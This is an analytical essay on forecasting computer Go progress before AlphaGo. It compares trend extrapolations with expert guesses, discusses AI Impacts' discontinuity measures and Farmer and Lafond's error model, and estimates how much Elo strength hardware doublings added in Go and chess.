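Grace's figure covers three decades, a much longer period than the handicap games, and draws on several kinds of evidence. The Ing prize games are the oldest evidence with exact results. Goliath won at 17 stones in 1991. HandTalk won at 15 and at 13 on the same day in November 1995, then at 11 in 1997. In each of the next three years, the challenger lost all three of its games at nine stones. The winning handicap therefore fell by six stones in six years, counting to the last win, or in nine years, counting to the end of the prize in 2000. Grace describes the rate as a bit under a stone a year, and jumpy. For more recent years, she found that Zen's rank on the KGS server had risen by close to one dan a year. A separate list of when programs first held a KGS rank for at least 20 rated games in a row also gave around a stone a year.

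The Ing results look a lot like the later ones, with no new record for four years and then two steps in a day. Anyone who knew that history in 2015 had good reason to doubt that the flat stretch since 2012 would last, because programs had stalled for longer before and then improved again.

But the long-run rate is less certain than a round number suggests. HandTalk's results in 1997 convert to about 6 kyu, and Zen's in March 2012 to 5½ dan. That is a gain of 10½ grades in a little over 14 years, or 0.7 a year, which puts the even game at around the end of 2016. Another page on computer-go.info puts the strongest programs of 1997 at around 1 kyu. Starting from there, the gain is only about 0.4 of a grade a year, and the predicted date moves to 2021. The dates differ because the estimates of programs' strength in 1997 differ, and later data can't settle which estimate is right.

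### Zen's ranks on KGS

Server ranks provide a second series. The programmer Chris Ball's blog post *Computers are very good at the game of Go* (23 February 2012) gives Zen's KGS rank as 1 dan in 2009, 3 dan in 2010, 4 dan in 2011 and 5 dan in 2012. The average rate is 1.33 dan a year and the least-squares slope is 1.3, so the choice of method makes little difference here. If a professional 9-dan corresponds to 9 dan on KGS, Zen was four grades short and would have reached that level at this rate around the beginning of 2015.

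The predicted date depends heavily on how KGS ranks compare with European ones. Ball first assumed that KGS ranks were at least as demanding. Readers commenting on *Computers are very good at the game of Go* told him that a KGS 5-dan was nearer to a European 3-dan, and he accepted the correction. If the gap to a 9-dan was six grades instead of four, the same slope gives a date in the second half of 2016.

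The series also depends on how fast the games were. In June 2011 a forum user reported that Zen was holding 5 dan in games at 15 seconds a move. The same software on the same hardware was only 4 dan with longer time limits, and it didn't reach 5 dan in those slower games until January 2012. Ball's figure of 4 dan for 2011 matches the slower games. The rise was steeper in fast games. Zen first held 3 dan steadily in August 2010, according to yoyoma in *Computers reach 5d on KGS*, and computers reached 6 dan in March 2012. They gained three grades in 19 months, and at that pace they would reach 9 dan after another 19 months, in October 2013.

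Two forum polls show what Go players made of this at the time. In June 2011, 19 of 30 voters in *Computers reach 5d on KGS* expected a program to hold 6 dan within a year, and one reached that rank about nine months later. In a a second poll, *Computers reach 6d on KGS*, which closed in April 2012, 22 of 27 voters expected a steady 7 dan within two years. One participant wrote that even two years would be a major slowdown. But Brundage reports that it took until January 2016 for an experimental version of Zen, with the help of neural networks, to be ranked briefly at 7 dan. Both times, the voters seem to have extended the recent trend, which lasted long enough for the first prediction but not the second.

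### Forecasts made before AlphaGo

The earliest numerical forecast dates from August 1997, when players on the Foresight Exchange, an online prediction game with a betting market, put the chance of a computer becoming Go champion before 2020 at about 60% (Finney, 1997, *Re: Computers and games*). The same year, Darren Cook surveyed Go programmers and others on when a program would reach amateur 1-dan. John Tromp, then a 1-kyu amateur, thought the answers too optimistic and bet $1,000 that no program would beat him in a match before 2011. He won the bet in December 2010 by beating The Many Faces of Go 4–0. In January 2012, about a year after the bet's deadline, he lost a rematch 3–1 to another program, Zen.

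Feng-hsiung Hsu was the chief engineer of Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world chess champion in 1997. In *Cracking Go*, Hsu (2007) argued that Deep Blue's method, searching enormous numbers of positions on fast hardware, could produce a Go machine of world-champion strength within a decade. He was right about the date, but his argument turned out to be wrong. He expected Monte Carlo techniques to play no significant part in beating the best humans, and AlphaGo relied on them.

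Brundage reports that in 2011 Yamashita extrapolated the progress of Go programs and predicted superhuman play in four years. Nick Bostrom made the other known extrapolation in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). He noted that programs had been improving by about one dan a year and that Zen had reached 6 dan in fast games, and concluded that they might beat the world champion in about a decade. His rate is essentially Grace's, but ten years at one dan a year implies that the champion was about ten grades above Zen, whereas Wedd's rules would put the gap at about three.

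The other predictions are guesses. David Levy, the chess master who correctly predicted that a program would beat the world chess champion in 1997, recalls in Huffington Post's *The Games Computers Play* that he had long told people to expect the same in Go around 2035. A user called palapiku guessed "maybe 10 years" on the Go forum in June 2011. In March 2012 RBerenguel, a 5-kyu amateur, guessed about five years "at least" in Althofer's forum thread *Provocative Question*. Coulom guessed "maybe ten years" in 2014, and Bowling guessed five at most in 2015.

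| Forecaster and year | Basis | Date given | Compared with March 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foresight Exchange, 1997 | Betting odds | 60% chance before 2020 | It happened in time |
| Levy, before 2016 | Judgement | About 2035 | 19 years too late |
| Hsu, 2007 | Argument from chess | Possible by 2017 | It happened in time |
| Yamashita, 2011 | Extrapolation | 2015 | About 1 year too early |
| palapiku, 2011 | Judgement | About 2021 | 5 years too late |
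| RBerenguel, 2012 | Judgement | 2017 or later | At least 1 year too late |
| Bostrom, 2014 | Extrapolation | About 2024 | 8 years too late |
| Coulom, 2014 | Judgement | About 2024 | 8 years too late |
| Bowling, 2015 | Judgement | By 2020 | It happened in time |

### Did simple models beat intuition?

*Modeling Progress in AI*, by Brundage, cites earlier research which found that quantitative technology forecasts do better than qualitative ones, short-term forecasts better than long-term ones, and, in AI, predictions from models better than predictions from intuition. Applying this to Go, Brundage argues that people should never have taken gut feelings like Coulom's very seriously, and that the few real extrapolations "weren't that far off", though he names only Yamashita's. He also doubts that any extrapolation from recent years would have suggested a wait of ten years or more.

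Bostrom's extrapolation suggested about ten years. Of the two extrapolations made in advance, Yamashita's missed by one year and Bostrom's by eight. Coulom's guess, also from 2014, missed by eight years too. Bowling's judgement held up, and a 5-kyu amateur came closer than Coulom, who wrote Crazy Stone. The rule about short-term forecasts doesn't hold up well either, since the market odds of 1997 and Yamashita's 2011 extrapolation look better than the two forecasts of 2014.

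Yamashita may also have been lucky in when he made his prediction. Brundage concedes that progress in KGS ranks later slowed and that a forecaster who redid the calculation in early 2015 would probably have predicted a later date. Extrapolating at Grace's rate gives September 2015 from the 2012 record but September 2018 from the 2015 record, so three more years of data would have made the prediction less accurate.

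"A simple model" can mean many different methods. The nine calculations from Wedd's games give answers ranging from 2013 to never, a wider spread than the human guesses. Some are within a few months of the actual date, so anyone who already knows that date can find a simple model that gets it right. For a fair test, the forecaster has to choose the data, the curve and the milestone before the event. For Go, only Yamashita and Bostrom are known to have done that, and we have Yamashita's forecast only through Brundage's summary.

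A trend line fitted to the work of individuals and small university groups predicts what such groups will do next, but not whether a large company will join in. According to Brundage, Alex Champandard recalled that people at a gathering of game-AI experts about a year before AlphaGo generally agreed that a concerted effort by Google or another company could speed up progress in Go. They identified the right condition, though they didn't predict when it would be met.

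None of this shows that intuition is better. The forecasts all concern a single event, so their errors are not independent. If DeepMind had chosen a different game, Coulom and Bostrom might look prescient and Bowling rash. Some of the forecasts are also hard to score. "At most five years" is correct whether the event happens in a month or in the fifth year, so it can't be ranked against a single date like 2015. The market gave the result a 60% probability, only 1.2 times that of a coin toss, so it deserves very little credit for being right. People also remember forecasts selectively, and DeepMind had a reason to quote the pessimists, as Brundage had to quote Yamashita.

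A proper comparison would need model and expert forecasts, written down in advance, for many separate milestones. If models and experts were equally good, models would still win five out of five independent comparisons about 3% of the time, so even that result would only just be convincing. Go before AlphaGo provides one milestone, on which the model and expert forecasts tied.

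## Measuring how early a result was and how surprising

A result can come well ahead of a trend line without being very surprising, because some trends are so erratic that large misses are normal. Judging a result like AlphaGo's therefore requires estimating both how many years early it came and how likely a miss of that size was.

### Years ahead of trend

A common way to count the years comes from AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*. AI Impacts, a research group, searched the history of technology for sudden jumps in order to judge how likely one is in AI. Its rule is

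years ahead = (new value − last value) / past yearly rate − years elapsed

In its example, the last record, set five years ago, is 600 units, and progress has averaged 2 units a year. A new development then reaches 800 units. The 200-unit gain would have taken 100 years at the old rate but took five, so the development is 95 years ahead of trend.

For an exponential trend, the same rule applies to the logarithms of the values. Suppose the 600 units had been growing by a third of a percent a year, which also comes to 2 units in the first year. Reaching 800 would then take about 86 years, and the development would be 81 years ahead. AI Impacts assumes a straight line or an exponential unless the data very clearly follow something else, and uses the average rate over the period it considers relevant. It expects the same rate to continue after a single jump, but changes that expectation after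 two in a row.

AI Impacts counts a jump of at least ten years as a substantial discontinuity and one of at least a hundred years as a large one. A researcher then judges whether the jump is "robust", meaning that the earlier trend was clear enough to establish that the new point departs from it. This judgment is necessary because the formula produces a precise figure even when the data are sparse or fit no curve well.

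### What the search found

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) covers 38 trends in about 21 areas, from bridge spans to explosives. Twenty of the trends contain at least one jump of ten years or more. The 88 such jumps come from only 63 events, since one event can appear in several trends. Ten events produced a jump that was both robust and at least a century long. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) counts another five events whose jumps were robust but smaller. The other 48 events, about three quarters of the 63, departed from trends too unclear for the departure to be remarkable.

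Nuclear weapons are among the ten. Explosives had taken about a thousand years to go from half as powerful as TNT, weight for weight, to twice as powerful. The first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT, a jump that AI Impacts puts at roughly 7,000 years of progress. By contrast, ratings of the best chess programs from 1984 to 2018 show no jump of more than ten years. Image recognition shows none either when AlexNet, a neural network that sharply cut error rates, arrived in 2012, though there were only two years of earlier competition results to compare it with.

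These figures are a poor guide to how often ordinary technologies jump, because AI Impacts started from about ninety suggestions of possible discontinuities and pursued the ones that looked promising and had usable data. It therefore describes its results as a "loose upper bound" on the frequency in similar trends. On average, 1.4% of new data points in a trend were large, robust discontinuities, and a more representative sample would presumably give a lower figure.

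The size of a jump can also depend a lot on the assumed curve. The *Great Eastern*, a nineteenth-century steamship, weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship. It was around 400 years ahead if ships were growing along a straight line or an exponential. But the warships that AI Impacts used for comparison had followed something closer to a hyperbola, a curve that rises towards infinity as it approaches a fixed date. Grace finds that the ship was only 11 or 13 years ahead on that curve.

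Other jumps appear when steady progress crosses a threshold. In 1919 the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic was about four times as fast as the fastest liner. Aeroplanes had been getting faster for 16 years, but none of that progress counted towards the Atlantic record until one could fly the whole distance. Grace estimates that the Wright brothers' first aeroplane would have been just six years ahead of ships in 1903 if it had had the range. Beating a professional at Go is also a threshold. A program can improve steadily for decades without winning, then start winning within a year or two, so a list of milestones will show a jump even if the program's strength rose steadily.

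### Applying the rule to AlphaGo

On Wedd's scale, an even win over Lee Sedol is 3½ stones better than a four-stone win over a 9-dan, or 3½ years of progress at Grace's rate of one stone a year. AlphaGo was therefore 2½ years early if we count from the four-stone win of March 2015, a year before the match, but half a year late if we count from the first such win, in March 2012.

An analyst could also measure the win over Lee from other starting points. One is Zen's win in an even game against Yoshikuni Tanaka in March 2014, listed by computer-go.info, which estimates Tanaka's strength at amateur 6-dan. Another is AlphaGo's own win over Fan Hui, who counts as 6⅔ dan.

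| Starting point | Strength | Win over Fan Hui | Win over Lee Sedol |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2012, Zen beats Takemiya with four stones | 5½ dan | 2.4 years late | 0.5 years late |
| March 2014, Zen beats Tanaka in an even game | 6 dan | 0.9 years late | 1.0 year early |
| March 2015, DolBaram beats Cho with four stones | 5½ dan | 0.6 years early | 2.5 years early |
| October 2015, AlphaGo beats Fan Hui | 6⅔ dan | – | 1.9 years early |

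The starting point matters this much because, at a constant rate, the years gained or lost in successive periods add up. Between March 2012 and March 2015 the record against 9-dans did not improve while the trend line rose by three stones, so programs fell three years behind. AlphaGo then made up 2½ of those years. Counting from 2015 leaves out the earlier loss, so AlphaGo comes out 2½ years ahead of the trend instead of half a year behind it.

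AI Impacts' rule of counting from the last data point doesn't settle which figure is right, because March 2015 is a data point only if the analyst adds a new entry when a program merely equals the standing record. The 2012 figure is the relevant one for checking a forecast made in 2012, while the 2015 figure is better for judging whether the year before the match was unusually productive.

The estimate also depends on the assumed rate of improvement. HandTalk's results in 1997 and Zen's in 2012 imply a gain of 0.7 stones a year instead of one. At that rate, gaining 3½ stones takes five years, so AlphaGo was four years early counting from 2015 and one year early counting from 2012.

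All these figures are calculated as if AlphaGo were exactly as strong as the person it beat, but a win sets only a rough lower limit on a program's strength. AlphaGo scored 80% against Lee, which corresponds to a lead of about 240 Elo points, or roughly one amateur rank by Silver and colleagues' conversion. Using that lead adds a year to every figure in the last column, which makes the win half a year early even from 2012. But five games are too few to establish a lead of that size. If the two had been equally strong, AlphaGo would still have scored 4–1 or better about 19% of the time.

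The starting value is uncertain for the same reason. DolBaram might have won with three stones, though Crazy Stone's loss that day suggests the best programs were not much above 6½ dan. If they were already at 6½, the win over Lee was 1½ years early, counting from March 2015. If they were at 5½ and AlphaGo was a full rank stronger than Lee, the win was 3½ years early. That range fits Brundage's "a few years ahead of schedule" better than DeepMind's figure of a decade.

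None of this comes near AI Impacts' ten-year threshold. To be ten years ahead, AlphaGo would have needed to gain 11 stones in the year to March 2016, and it could then have given Lee an eight-stone handicap. Even in 2026, KataGo lost two games out of three when it gave Shin Jinseo two stones. There was probably not enough room left at the top of the scale for a ten-year jump, so the lack of one is only weak evidence that progress was smooth.

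### How large a miss to expect

Counting years doesn't account for how erratic the trend was. If the yearly changes in AI Impacts' example average 2 units with a standard deviation of 80, the total change over five years has a standard deviation of about 180 from chance alone. The probability of a rise of at least 200 units is then about one in seven, yet a 200-unit rise would still count as a jump of 95 years.

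Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, worked out how large forecast errors should be. They model progress as a random walk with drift:

*y*(*t*) = *y*(*t* − 1) + μ + *n*(*t*)

Here *y* is the measure of progress (in their data, the logarithm of a technology's cost), μ is the drift, or average yearly change, and *n* is a random shock with mean zero and variance σ². The shocks are independent of one another. A forecaster who has seen *m* yearly changes estimates the drift by their average, μ̂, and predicts the value τ years ahead as *y*(*t*) + μ̂τ. The error then has two parts:

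error = τ(μ − μ̂) + the sum of the next τ shocks

Each shock has variance σ², so the sum of τ shocks has variance τσ². The average of *m* changes has variance σ²/*m*. Multiplying an error by τ multiplies its variance by τ², so the mistake about the drift contributes σ²τ²/*m*. Past and future shocks are independent, which means the variances add:

variance of the error = σ²(τ + τ²/*m*)

With ten yearly changes in the data, the variance of the forecast error is 1.1σ² one year ahead and 20σ² ten years ahead. Nearly all the error in a short-range forecast comes from new shocks. When the forecast covers a longer period than the data, most of it comes from error in the estimated rate.

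In practice σ is unknown too, and the forecaster must estimate it from the same few changes. The errors then follow Student's *t*-distribution with *m* − 1 degrees of freedom, which has fatter tails than the normal distribution. A 95% prediction interval is the range that should contain the new value 95 times in 100 if the trend continues. It extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the forecast when σ is known, and 2.78 when σ is estimated from five yearly changes.

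The random walk model also bears on whether to start from 2012 or 2015. With a fitted trend line, a forecaster would treat a bad year as a temporary dip and expect programs to make up the three lost years. With a random walk, the forecaster starts from the latest value and doesn't expect programs to recover lost ground. Farmer and Lafond found that the random walk gave more accurate forecasts on average, especially at short range. That favours starting from 2015, provided the plateau was real. If programs kept improving but whole-stone handicaps hid the improvement, some of AlphaGo's apparent gain had happened before March 2015.

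### How the formula did on past technologies

Farmer and Lafond tested the formula on 53 technologies, mostly chemicals, with some energy, computer hardware and consumer goods. For each year in each series, they estimated the drift from only the previous five changes and forecast up to 20 years ahead. This gave 6,391 forecasts to compare with what happened.

The errors grew with the forecast horizon much as the simple formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large, so the formula's intervals should have been about 1.4 times as wide. The likely reason is that shocks are correlated from year to year, so a good year tends to follow a good year. Adding this correlation made the model fit well at nearly every horizon, but Farmer and Lafond chose its strength (a parameter of 0.63) to match these same errors. Averaging the values estimated from the individual technologies gave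 only 0.25.

To test the formula, Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and dropped 13 whose improvement over the full period was not statistically significant. A forecaster at the time couldn't have known which ones to drop, so the real errors may well be larger than the test showed. They also found that faster-improving technologies were more erratic, with the standard deviation of the shocks rising by about 0.76 for each unit of improvement rate. A field that improves as fast as AI should therefore routinely produce large forecast errors.

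Better inputs might not improve forecasts much. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compared forecasts based on the date with forecasts based on how many units manufacturers had produced so far. In the vast majority of cases, the two erred in the same direction and by a similar amount.

### A rough interval for Go

For Go, the yearly changes come from the standing record against 9-dans at the end of each March. The record was 2½ dan from 2009 to 2011 and 5½ dan from 2012 to 2015, based on computer-go.info's match list and Wedd's conversion. The six yearly changes are therefore 0, 0, 3, 0, 0 and 0 stones, with an average of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 1.22.

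The forecast for March 2016 is 5½ + ½ = 6 dan. With τ = 1 and *m* = 6, the standard error is 1.22 × √(1 + 1/6) = 1.32 stones. The multiplier for five degrees of freedom is 2.57, so the 95% prediction interval runs from 2.6 to 9.4 dan. AlphaGo's 9 dan falls just inside it. Under the model, the probability of a result at least that high is about 3.6%. Widening the interval by a factor of 1.4, based on Farmer and Lafond's data, raises that probability to about 8%.

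The same calculation gives a probability of about one in five that a program could beat Fan Hui in October 2015. So by this measure, the win over Fan, which DeepMind announced as a breakthrough, was not particularly surprising, and the win over Lee five months later was moderately surprising.

A forecast starting in March 2012 is based on only three yearly changes and extends four years ahead. Its central estimate is 9½ dan, half a stone above Lee, but the 95% interval extends almost 23 stones either side. Although the estimate was nearly right, the forecast was too uncertain to rely on.

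These probabilities are crude. Five zeros and a three look nothing like draws from a normal distribution, partly because handicaps come in whole stones. The lower part of the interval is also impossible, because a record can't fall. The calculation can support a statement such as "unlikely, but not wildly so", but it is too imprecise for the difference between 3.6% and 8% to be meaningful.

### Watching many tests at once

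A probability of one in 28 means less if people were watching 28 games. Suppose each of *N* independent tests has a probability *p* of producing a result that looks extreme in a given year. The chance that at least one of them does is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*

For *p* = 3.6% and 20 tests, the chance of at least one false alarm is 52%. AI researchers follow far more than 20 games and benchmarks, year after year, so striking results should turn up regularly even if every trend continues unchanged. Those results become famous, while the tests that stayed on trend get little attention. To keep the chance of any false alarm at about 5% across 20 tests, an analyst would have to ignore every result less extreme than about one in 400.

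Real tests are not independent, because one improvement in methods can raise many scores at once. This lowers the chance of at least one extreme result but makes it more likely that several occur together. If five benchmarks jump in the same month, a single improvement may have caused all five jumps.

Go was not chosen as a test case entirely in hindsight, because people had been betting on computer Go since 1997 and it was the obvious next game after chess. But DeepMind chose to work on it, and would have attracted far less attention if AlphaGo had lost.

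Choosing the scale after seeing the result can also make a jump disappear. A participant in *observed patterns around major technological advancements*, an online discussion about nuclear weapons and other inventions, objects to picking the time window and the metric "in order to fit a narrative". The choice can make a large difference. Switching to a hyperbola cuts the *Great Eastern*'s 400-year jump by more than 380 years.

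### How common are discontinuities?

AI Impacts went looking for discontinuities, so its results can't provide a base rate for how often ordinary technologies have them. The forecaster Nuño Sempere tried to estimate that rate from 50 technologies on a Wikipedia list of histories of technology. He judged that 19 had a discontinuity, 13 might have and 18 probably didn't. He called 12 of the possible discontinuities big, which is 24% of the list. He guessed that a third of those would pass AI Impacts' test for large and robust discontinuities. That would be four technologies, or 8%, which he rounded to about 10%.

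He also estimated how often big jumps happen. Leaving out printing, they came on average 88 years after 1750 or after the technology began, whichever was later. That suggests a chance of roughly 1% a year for a technology that has a big jump at some point, and about 0.1% a year for one picked at random.

Wikipedia's editors presumably didn't choose technologies for their jumps, so the list is a fairer sample than AI Impacts'. But Sempere relied on his judgement after reading about each technology, mostly on Wikipedia, and didn't measure anything. He suspects that his interest in discontinuities led him to see too many.

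Critics have disputed particular entries. The list includes the MOSFET, the transistor that made integrated circuits practical, as a possible big jump. But it was at first slower and less reliable than its rival, and the growth of computing power per dollar hardly changed when it appeared in 1959. Aviation started from nothing when few people were working on it, whereas AI has had decades of heavy effort, which tends to use up the easy jumps. Petroleum use soared after 1850, but the amount of fuel people burn doesn't measure what they are able to do.

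One could also argue that his figure for large and robust jumps is too low. Seven of the technologies he marked as plausible big discontinuities overlap with AI Impacts' cases, and AI Impacts found a large, robust jump in three of them, more than the third he assumed. But seven cases are too few to show much, and some of his entries are whole fields, such as robotics, which have more chances to include a jump because they contain many technologies.

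AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches people in all areas) says that jumps of more than about ten years "seem to be rare" on measures that people naturally care about. After the search, AI Impacts reported that discontinuities were more common than Grace had previously thought, "though still not that common". This is compatible with Sempere's 24%, because that is the chance of a big jump at some point in a technology's whole history, and the chance that any particular result is one must be much smaller.

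The base rate makes a difference to how someone should read a surprising result. Take 1% as the chance that a given year brings a real break in the trend, and suppose a break would produce a result as good as AlphaGo's half the time. Without a break, the Go calculation gives such a result a probability of 3.6%. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a break after seeing the result is

0.01 × 0.5 / (0.01 × 0.5 + 0.99 × 0.036) ≈ 12%

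If the prior probability of a break in the trend is 1%, a continuing trend is therefore still the more likely explanation for a one-in-28 surprise. But that prior is for someone who knows nothing about the field. Anyone who knew in 2015 that DeepMind had assigned a large team and a lot of hardware to Go had reason to start higher. With a prior of 10%, the same result raises the probability of a break to about 61%.

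## How much playing strength extra hardware buys

DeepMind's large supply of hardware was a reason to expect a strong result from AlphaGo, but judging AlphaGo's methods requires estimating how much strength the hardware added.

The basic correction converts a program's rating into the rating it would have had on a reference machine:

adjusted rating = observed rating − *g* × log₂(*C*/*C*₀)

Here *C* is the program's play-time compute, *C*₀ is the reference amount and *g* is the number of Elo points gained per doubling. The logarithm is the number of doublings from *C*₀ to *C*. If a program used eight times the reference amount, that is three doublings, so with *g* = 100 the adjustment subtracts 300 points from its rating. If a program used less than the reference amount, the adjustment raises its rating. Nearly all the uncertainty in the adjustment comes from *g*.

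### Measuring the gain per doubling

To measure *g*, researchers run the same program at two speeds. Halving the thinking time, or the number of simulated games per move, has much the same effect as halving the speed of the machine, so one computer is enough. They can then play the two versions against each other. If the faster one scores 64%, the Elo formula gives a gain of 100 points. They can also play both versions against a third program and compare the scores.

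Either method takes a lot of games. If the players are evenly matched and there are no draws, the 95% margin of error after *n* games is about 680/√*n* Elo points. That is 68 points after 100 games, which is too large to tell a gain of 50 from a gain of 100, and just under 10 points after 5,000.

The measured gain also depends on the opponent. Baudiš and Gailly (2012) report in *PACHI* that doubling their open-source Go program from one processor core to two gained it 380 points against the one-core version. It gained only 150 against Fuego, a rival program with different algorithms. Two copies of a program evaluate positions in the same way, so the faster copy probably finds most of what the slower one finds and a bit more. A different program can exploit weaknesses that extra speed doesn't fix. In conference slides on the same work, *Pachi* (2011), Baudiš and Gailly ask other researchers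 to "avoid self-play experiments".

Gains may be smaller still against people. Coulom, who wrote Crazy Stone, said in the online discussion *Go questions* that a gain against another Monte Carlo program was usually worth half as much against a classical program such as GNU Go. He sometimes measured an improvement of 100 points against programs but saw almost none against people on KGS. He was mostly describing changes to the program, but he guessed that faster hardware would also help less against people. An analyst who applies *g* from games between programs to a match against a human champion will therefore probably subtract too much.

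### Go programs before AlphaGo

Baudiš and Gailly made the best measurement on the full board. They held Fuego at 550,000 simulations per move and varied Pachi from 15,625 to 8 million, a range of nine doublings, with 5,000 games for each test. Pachi gained about 100 Elo points per doubling in the middle of the range, where the two programs had equal resources, and about 50 at the top. They saw no sign of a plateau, but could not test higher settings because each game at the highest one already took more than nine hours.

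A 2008 study by Don Dailey tested MoGo, then one of the best programs, and FatMan, a much weaker one. MoGo started at 64 simulations per move and FatMan at 1,024, which made them about equally strong, and each level of the study doubled those numbers. According to Grace, both programs gained roughly 100 points per doubling, with diminishing gains.

That average hides a wide range. Dailey also tested MoGo against GNU Go alone, to see whether games between similar programs had distorted the ratings, and McIntyre (2008), in *Is Rémi correct?*, passed on his figures. Ratings for higher levels appear in a forum discussion by topazg, in *Computer are strong?!*. Together they give these average gains:

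| MoGo's levels | Elo per doubling, main study | Elo per doubling, against GNU Go alone |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 6 | 257 | 191 |
| 6 to 10 | 125 | 90 |
| 10 to 16 | 82 | – |

The gains against GNU Go are about a quarter smaller, in line with Coulom's warning. Dailey used a slightly different setting of GNU Go in the second test, but he doubted that this explained the whole difference.

The study's games were on a 9-by-9 board, which is a more serious limitation for anyone interested in AlphaGo. A smaller test of MoGo against GNU Go on the full board gave a similar average of 96 points per doubling. MoGo started level with GNU Go and won 61%, 79% and 84% of its games after one, two and three doublings.

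Bourki, Chaslot and colleagues (2010), in *Scalability and Parallelization of Monte-Carlo Tree Search*, compared the two board sizes directly. They played MoGo against a copy with half as many simulations. Converted from win rates to Elo points, the gains were:

| Simulations per move | 9-by-9 board | Full board |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 to 2,000 | 156 | 392 |
| 4,000 to 8,000 | 137 | 295 |
| 16,000 to 32,000 | 119 | 243 |
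| 256,000 to 512,000 | 78 | 60 |

These figures come from self-play, so the gains against other opponents are probably smaller. The decline is still informative because every row uses the same kind of opponent. On the full board, the last doubling added less than a sixth as much strength as the first.

Extra compute doesn't fix some weaknesses. Bourki and colleagues tested MoGo on a position with a capturing race, in which two groups of stones are each trying to capture the other first. MoGo had already won the race and should have played elsewhere, as even a beginner could have seen. It played elsewhere every time with 1,000 simulations per move, but only 58% of the time with 30,000.

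### Counting processors in a cluster

The correction also assumes that *C* measures usable compute. Processors in one machine share memory, so they can all work on the same search tree. In a cluster, each machine has its own memory and sends summaries to the others over a network, and some of the work is wasted.

Pachi used up to 22 cores on one machine with almost no loss. On a cluster, it gained only 200 Elo points against Fuego when Baudiš and Gailly increased the number of machines from two to 64, or 40 points per doubling. Using 128 machines brought no clear further gain. MoGo seems to have done far better, since MoGo on 32 machines beat MoGo on one in 95% of full-board games, which is about 103 points per doubling. But much of the difference between the two programs could come from MoGo's result being measured in self-play.

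Pachi's ranks on KGS provide a rough check against human opponents. It held 1 dan with eight threads (streams of computation that run at the same time) and 3 dan on a cluster of 64 machines with 22 threads each. The cluster had 176 times as many threads, or about 7.5 doublings, and gained two ranks. At 100 Elo points per doubling and 230 per rank, it should have gained more than three. The processors were not identical, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that an analyst who only counts processors will overcorrect for hardware.

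### The error from a constant *g*

MoGo's ratings make it possible to try the correction on a case where the answer is known. At level 16 of Dailey's study MoGo rated 2,959. Suppose an analyst wants its rating on the hardware of level 6, which is ten doublings lower. With *g* = 100,

adjusted rating = 2,959 − 100 × 10 = 1,959

MoGo's actual rating at level 6 was 1,971, so the correction is almost exactly right. This is partly luck, because the gains per doubling were below 100 points near the top of the range and above 100 near the bottom, and the errors cancelled. Correcting down to level 1, fifteen doublings below the top, gives 1,459, but the actual rating was 688. An analyst who had measured *g* only at the top, where the last doubling added 66 points, would estimate MoGo's level 6 rating at 2,299, which is 328 points too high.

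The safer method is to add up the measured gain for each doubling between the two machines. This requires the whole curve, but analysts often have only one or two points on it.

Treating *g* as constant can also mislead in the other direction, by making people expect too much from faster machines. At the time of the *Go questions* discussion, the best programs needed about five handicap stones against professionals, which Coulom valued at more than 1,000 Elo points. At a constant 100 points per doubling, a computer a few thousand times faster would have closed that gap. Coulom concluded that "we need better algorithms", because he expected Crazy Stone to lose even if it ran a million times faster.

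The curve also varies between programs. *ELF OpenGo* (2019) describes Facebook's open version of AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learns board games entirely by playing itself. Facebook's program was far stronger than Pachi, but doubling its simulations once it was fully trained still added about 200 points. So diminishing returns don't set in at any fixed level of strength, and a value of *g* measured on older programs may not hold for AlphaGo, for which DeepMind published separate figures.

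### Chess

Ken Thompson measured this for chess in the late 1970s by playing his machine BELLE against a copy that searched one level deeper, meaning one more move by either side. Grace reports that each extra level was worth around 200 rating points between ratings of 1,400 and 2,000, and less above that. The best programs of 1980 were rated about 2,000. Each match had only 20 games, so any single figure has a margin of error of 150 points or more. The regular pattern across several levels is therefore better evidence than any one match.

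David Levy and Monty Newborn estimated that searching one level deeper takes about six times the speed. A program that examined every move would need about 35 times the speed, but real programs skip lines that cannot affect their choice. A sixfold increase is about 2.6 doublings, so BELLE's 200 points per level come to about 77 points per doubling of speed.

Ernst Heinz later looked for diminishing returns with a far larger sample. He played 17,150 games between copies of Fritz 6, a strong commercial program, at search depths from 5 to 12 levels. He found, with 95% confidence, that the value of an extra level fell as the search got deeper.

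Points per level are a poor guide to the value of hardware, though. A participant in *Computer Chess Strength*, an online discussion, estimates that an extra level adds about 50 points to newer programs, a quarter of Thompson's figure. But newer programs search more selectively, and an extra level often takes less than twice the time, so they gain at least 50 points or so per doubling, not very far below BELLE's 77.

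The usual figure for modern programs is about 70 points per doubling, but it depends heavily on the starting speed. One experimenter put it at around 300 points for a very slow machine and 30 after about ten more doublings. In *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*, the open-source program Stockfish 8 lost only 14 points when its time for the whole game was cut from 90 seconds to 45. That result comes from 100 games. If none were draws, the margin of error would be 68 points, and the result would be consistent with the usual 70. But strong programs draw often, and if four games in five were draws, the margin would be about 30 points, which would rule out a loss of 70.

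### Hardware's share of past progress

A value for *g* lets researchers estimate the gains that faster machines would have supplied and subtract them from the total, which separates hardware's part of a trend from the rest. Grace used this approach and found that algorithms contributed 50 to 100% as much as hardware, which puts hardware's share between a half and two thirds.

For chess, she estimates that programs improved by about 50 points a year over four decades and that roughly half of this came from hardware, though she calls the estimates of hardware's effect very noisy. Hardware's share depends on how many points each doubling of computer speed is worth. If speed doubled every two years and each doubling was worth 50 points, hardware supplied 25 points a year, or half the total. If each doubling was worth 77 points, as for BELLE, hardware's share was 77%.

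Levy and Newborn's historical evidence would make hardware's share higher still. They found that between 1978 and 1989, the best programs' ratings rose 200 points for each level of search that hardware added. Grace objects that this would leave almost no room for gains from better software. She points to Rybka, whose best 2006 version rated about 200 points below a later version on equal hardware.

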